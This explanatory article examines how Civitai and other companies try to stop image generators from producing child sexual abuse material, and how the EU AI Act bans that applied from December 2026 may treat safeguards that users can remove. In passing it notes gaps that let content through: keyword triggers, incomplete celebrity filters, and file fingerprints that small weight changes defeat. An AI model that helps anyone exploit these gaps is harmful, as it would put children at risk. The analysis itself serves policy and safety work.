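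On 5 December, the day of the first story, Civitai added an embedding called "Civitai Safe Helper (Minor)" to its generator. An embedding is a small file of learned text vectors that the generator adds to the prompt or the negative prompt. It steers the model at sampling time without changing the weights. The generator added the embedding whenever it detected a mature theme or keyword, and users could not opt out. Civitai said the embedding pushed the model away from generating children "as much as possible within the current parameters of the technology".

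By 8:30 that evening, Greenwich time, Civitai had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million pictures, without needing a new checkpoint. One user wrote that day that they had seen the embedding the night before, so Civitai may have added it shortly before the story came out.

The embedding's weak point is probably its trigger, because a prompt with no mature keyword might produce a sexual picture without activating it. Civitai also began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. In 404 Media's test, this filter blocked requests for two famous singers but let through sexual pictures of other celebrities.

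OctoML then added its own image filter to everything it generated for Civitai. The filter blocked the result of the prompt "woman nude", and a Civitai community manager warned users that it would probably block safe pictures too. Soon afterwards OctoML stopped doing business with Civitai. Civitai told its users that it had found a possible replacement and that sexual content might return the next day. Because OctoML ran the sampler, it could impose a safeguard that Civitai did not want, but only until Civitai found another host.

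### A module that suppresses a concept

In 2024 Civitai announced a more elaborate tool, the semi-permeable membrane (SPM). In a press release, the company called it "revolutionary" and claimed that it could disable a model's ability to generate harmful content, including child sexual abuse material, without reducing quality. The company published no test results with these claims and said the technology was still in testing on its platform.

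The method comes from *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu and colleagues, 2024). An SPM is a very small adapter. At each layer it affects, it reduces the layer's input x to a single number, then uses that number to scale a fixed vector, which it adds to the output:

output = Wx + γ(a·x)b

Here W is the layer's original weights, a and b are vectors that the developer trains, and γ is the module's strength.

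In the earlier projection edit example, the layer W = (2, 1) and the input x = (1, 2) gave an output of 4. Here a is the concept direction (0.6, 0.8), and b is −2, a single number because this layer has only one output. The dot product a·x is 2.2, so at full strength the output is 4 − 2 × 2.2 = −0.4, the same as after the projection edit. At half strength it is 1.8, and at zero strength it is 4 again, as if the module were absent. In a real module, training sets a and b, and an added technique called latent anchoring limits changes to other concepts.

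The module can be used for steering or for weight erasure. If γ is constant, a developer can add γbaᵀ to W and publish the result as an edited checkpoint. In the original method, γ depends on the prompt, so the module has little effect on unrelated requests but must run alongside the model.

Civitai's code page describes three ways to generate pictures with a module. Two of them, including loading it like an ordinary LoRA, don't adjust the module's strength to the prompt, so unrelated concepts change more. For its own generator, Civitai trains a separate module for each concept and merges the modules into one.

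The modules suit a site that hosts many models. A module for Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes up 1.7 MB, about a thousandth of the denoiser's size, and also works on closely related models such as version 1.5 without further training. Civitai can therefore train a module once and use it on many of the variants its users upload.

Civitai chose to suppress the concept of children in its image generation. A model can combine concepts it learned separately, so one trained on adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce abuse material even if its training data contained none. Suppressing either concept would reduce the risk. Civitai hosts a good deal of adult content and already bans photorealistic depictions of minors, so it loses less by suppressing the concept of children than by suppressing adult sexual content. A general-purpose service that made the same choice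 would lose family scenes and pictures of school classrooms.

### Where Civitai used the module

Thorn, a nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual abuse, has published progress reports on Civitai's safeguards. In 2024, Civitai and ten other companies, including Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, signed a set of child-safety principles that Thorn and All Tech Is Human wrote. The companies supply the information in the reports, and Thorn has not audited it.

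In the first *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Portnoff (2024) wrote that Civitai used the module only for models running on its hosted generator. Models that visitors downloaded did not have it. The second three-month report (Portnoff, 2024) recorded no further progress, because Civitai had given priority to other work. The table adds the third (Portnoff, 2025) and the first annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025). The table's third column counts models that Civitai removed because they could produce abuse material or other sexual content exploiting children.

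| Period | Where the module ran | Models removed | Removed models that returned with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| To July 2024 | Hosted generator | No figure | No figure |
| August to October 2024 | Hosted generator | About 5 to 10 a month | 1 |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Hosted generator, with plans to cover downloads | 198 since April 2024 | 15 since April 2024 |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Hosted generator, with plans to cover downloads | 282 | 15 |

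Civitai changed its hosted generator in about a day. A year after signing the principles, it had still not added equivalent protection to all the models it offered for download. It was testing the module on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but had applied it to only one series of models. Even if Civitai finishes this work, the original models are already public, which limits the protection that weight erasure can provide.

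Civitai also restricts some models to its own generator, where it can apply the module and filters. This closes the gap for those models on Civitai's site, but only because they can no longer be downloaded there.

### How well Civitai's safeguards work

Civitai states on its code page that the aim is to ensure "that no CSAM [child sexual abuse material] or Toxic Mature Content is generated" on its site. By January 2025, it had counted 178 cases of AI-generated CSAM in its generator's output since joining the initiative. Each had got past the prompt filter, and had either got past the module too or come from a model without it. Thorn's reports do not distinguish between these two routes.

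The true number is probably higher. Civitai began scanning all of its generator's output for minors and sexual content only in the third reporting period. It reported that its detectors were 75% to 80% accurate, but that figure is hard to interpret. In the same report, Civitai counted 252,511 prompts that broke its rules, or 0.027% of all requests. That implies about 935 million requests in roughly nine months, or more than 3 million a day. If the detectors wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless pictures, staff would have to review over 600,000 every day. The rate of false alarms must therefore be far lower, and the accuracy figure is little help in estimating how many illegal pictures the detectors miss.

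Besides the module, Civitai uses keyword and machine-learning filters, which also consider a user's earlier prompts, and sends flagged prompts to human reviewers. It warns users who seem to be asking for abuse material and suspends those who try repeatedly. According to Thorn (2025), by January 2025 the company had banned 17,436 accounts for breaking its rules. It also reported the 178 cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects such reports.

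These figures cannot show how much the module contributes. Civitai could measure that by running the same test prompts with and without the module, using a harmless stand-in for the forbidden content, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Safeguards at other companies

Invoke offers a hosted version of its image-generation software and an open-source edition that people install themselves. On the hosted version, Invoke monitors prompts, reports attempts to make abuse material, bans users and tries to stop them from returning with new accounts. It had reported 73 prompts by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025. The rise may not mean that abuse increased, because Invoke had meanwhile replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own, which it tuned to risk false alarms rather than miss cases.

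Invoke has no such figures for the open-source edition because it collects no data from it. That edition blocks models that Thorn lists as built to produce abuse material, and it directs people who try to use one to a website that offers help. But Invoke acknowledges that it cannot fully control how people use the software. Someone who can edit the source code can remove the block.

Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, gives nobody outside the company access to its models. Studios receive only the finished work, and Metaphysic's staff review everything before delivery. This is a stricter form of hosting than most businesses could use, since customers cannot send prompts.

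The chatbot company Mistral AI relied on Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, for image generation. As of April 2025, Mistral had not yet confirmed what Black Forest Labs did to limit its models' ability to produce abuse material. A company can therefore offer image generation without knowing what safeguards its supplier has in place.

The table classifies the safeguards that these companies describe.

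| Safeguard | Company | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt monitoring | Civitai, Invoke | Filter before generation |
| Embedding added after a mature keyword | Civitai | Steering, switched on by a prompt filter |
| Semi-permeable membrane | Civitai | Adapter that suppresses a concept during generation |
| Automatic image scanning | Civitai; OctoML in 2023 | Filter after generation |
| Human review of every result | Metaphysic | Filter after generation |

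Most of these safeguards are filters, but steering may be more common than it appears, because a company can steer its generator without announcing it. Filters have the practical advantage that staff can count the requests they block, review them and report them to the authorities. Steering changes the picture without flagging the request, so a service that only steered would have no flagged requests to investigate.

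### Filtering the training data

Developers who release weights need safeguards that still work after users download the model, such as filtered training data. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion 2.0. It produced even fewer inappropriate images when Schramowski and colleagues added safety guidance, but a user running the model locally can turn off the guidance but not the effects of the filtering.

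Some companies filter their training images for both illegal and sexual content. Google checks training images against digital fingerprints of known abuse material and uses classifiers to look for more. In 2025 it reported finding some in its datasets before training. Mistral, which trains no image generators, uses classifiers to remove all nudity from its image data but has not disclosed their accuracy. Checking for known abuse material is necessary, but it does not stop a model from combining adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children.

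Separating those two kinds of picture is difficult. Metaphysic says its detectors for sexual content are about 95% accurate, but its tools for estimating age perform less well. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested removing all images of children from the training data and showed that current detection methods miss some of them.

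Filtering children out of training data is difficult partly because of scale. If a dataset has 100 million pictures and 10 million of them show a child, a detector that finds 99% of those would still miss 100,000. The model may learn enough from the missed pictures for a hostile prompt to exploit, and someone with the weights could restore the missing knowledge with further training.

Removing all nudity has a different cost, since the model may draw bodies badly in medical illustrations and figure studies.

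Portnoff wrote in the first progress report that the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had included abuse material and that researchers had confirmed the model could generate more. Civitai's module is an attempt to repair this model and its many descendants.

### Checks, model cards and terms of use

A site that distributes weights can also check models before anyone downloads them. Civitai did not do this during the first year. It considered running each new model on an isolated group of processors with a fixed set of prompts and automatically scanning the results, but said it lacked the hardware for the number of uploads. In July 2024 it hoped to have a trial version later that year. According to the annual report, which covers the period to April 2025, Civitai still expected one "later this year".

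Without such tests, Civitai relied on user reports and on reviewing the text and sample pictures that accompany a model. When it removes a model, it keeps a digital fingerprint of the file to block the same file in future. It now also searches its existing collection for matches every day. But an exact fingerprint identifies only an identical file, so anyone who changes the weights slightly gets a file with a different fingerprint.

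A model card, the description published with a model, could tell users and hosts which safeguards the developer applied. Thorn's principles call for model cards to include a section on child safety. Civitai had not added one by April 2025, partly because it worried that the information could guide offenders to models without safeguards. Portnoff suggested using developers' answers in that section to decide whether to host a model, so that the site would reject models with poor answers instead of pointing offenders to them. This would still depend on developers answering honestly, or on someone checking their answers.

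Terms of use are the easiest measure to add to an open release. Meta's policy for its open models forbids using them to exploit children, and Civitai and Invoke have similar rules. These terms give a company grounds to close an account or, in principle, to sue. They can restrain another company that hosts the model, since it has a business to lose, but they do little to restrain an anonymous person who runs the model locally, where the developer cannot see how it is used.

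### Where abusive images come from

The evidence on whether offenders prefer hosted services or local pipelines is incomplete, but it suggests they use both. According to Portnoff and Simpson, as of November 2024 Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web sites devoted to child sexual abuse. Its weights are public, which suggests considerable use of local pipelines, but hosted services can offer the model too, so its popularity alone doesn't show where people run it.

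People also try to make abuse material on hosted services. Civitai judged that about 100,000 of the first 120,000 or so prompts it caught breaking its rules could have produced such material. Invoke was surprised at how often people tried on a commercial service, where the company can see what they type and report them.

These counts cannot show which source is larger. A hosted service can count attempts because every request passes through its machines. Nobody counts attempts on private computers, and Invoke's lack of data on its open-source edition is typical. A low number of reports from local users would not show how many pictures they make. The hosted figures also mix repeated attempts by one person with single attempts by many, and they change whenever a company changes its detector.

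A host's safeguards can still stop many pictures from being made, because some people who try a forbidden prompt on a website will lack the equipment or determination to set up a local generator. Others will switch to one, but the available figures aren't enough to estimate how many.

### The European ban

The European Union now prohibits some uses of image generators. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists banned practices, and an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more. EU legislators adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026 and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

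The first ban, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibits placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. It covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The second ban covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines it.

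The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include these bans. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, traces them to the Council, which represents the member states, in March 2026. The European Parliament proposed a similar prohibition on intimate content at the same time. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which carries the Council's announcement, gives the example of editing clothes out of an existing photo. A change counts as manipulation only if it exposes more of the body or alters the sexual activity shown, so adjusting a photo's brightness would presumably be allowed.

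Breaking either ban can cost up to €35 million, or up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a company whose turnover exceeds €500 million. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and people can complain to them or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The first ban covers realistic nudes of a particular person who hasn't agreed to them, and no single steering setting matches it. A general "nudity" direction would also suppress an oil painting of an invented nude, which the ban doesn't cover, and no direction in the denoiser can represent consent. An operator would have to combine information about whether the picture is realistic, whether it is intimate, whether it shows a recognisable person, and whether the service has evidence of consent. Steering can act on the result, for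 example by adding clothes when a prompt names a real person, but the operator needs another way to establish who is in the picture and what they agreed to.

### Would a removable safeguard count?

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* notes that the ban works differently for providers, which supply an AI system, and deployers, which use one in their work. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that providers may not place a system on the EU market without "adequate technical safeguards" against this material. His examples are safe prompt design and abuse detection.

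Both examples are software that surrounds the model, so a provider does not seem to need to change the model's weights to comply. For a hosted service, steering could reasonably be part of an adequate set of safeguards, because users cannot remove it. Steering alone would be harder to defend, because some hostile prompts still get past it.

A program that users install with steering switched on is a harder case. Its provider could argue that the system had a safeguard when it entered the market, and that a user who deletes the safeguard creates a different system. A regulator could answer that the purpose is to prevent the images, and that a provider should expect people to delete an easily removed component, as they did with Stable Diffusion's image filter. The argument would be stronger if the provider had also weakened the concept in the weights, because removing the steering would then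 not fully restore the model's ability to produce the images.

The bans apply to AI systems, and under the recitals of the original 2024 Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The bans might therefore cover weights published inside a working program but not weights published alone. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems would not help the program's provider, because it does not cover the practices in Article 5.

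This part of the law largely doesn't cover private users, because the 2024 Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law still applies to someone who makes abuse material at home, but it doesn't require the software to have safeguards against this.

Early enforcement has included the companies that help people find such software. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they limit the spread of "nudification" apps. None of these services is mainly a place to share model weights. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Developers of local software would face much less uncertainty if the Commission stated clearly whether "adequate" safeguards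 must keep working when a user tries to remove them.
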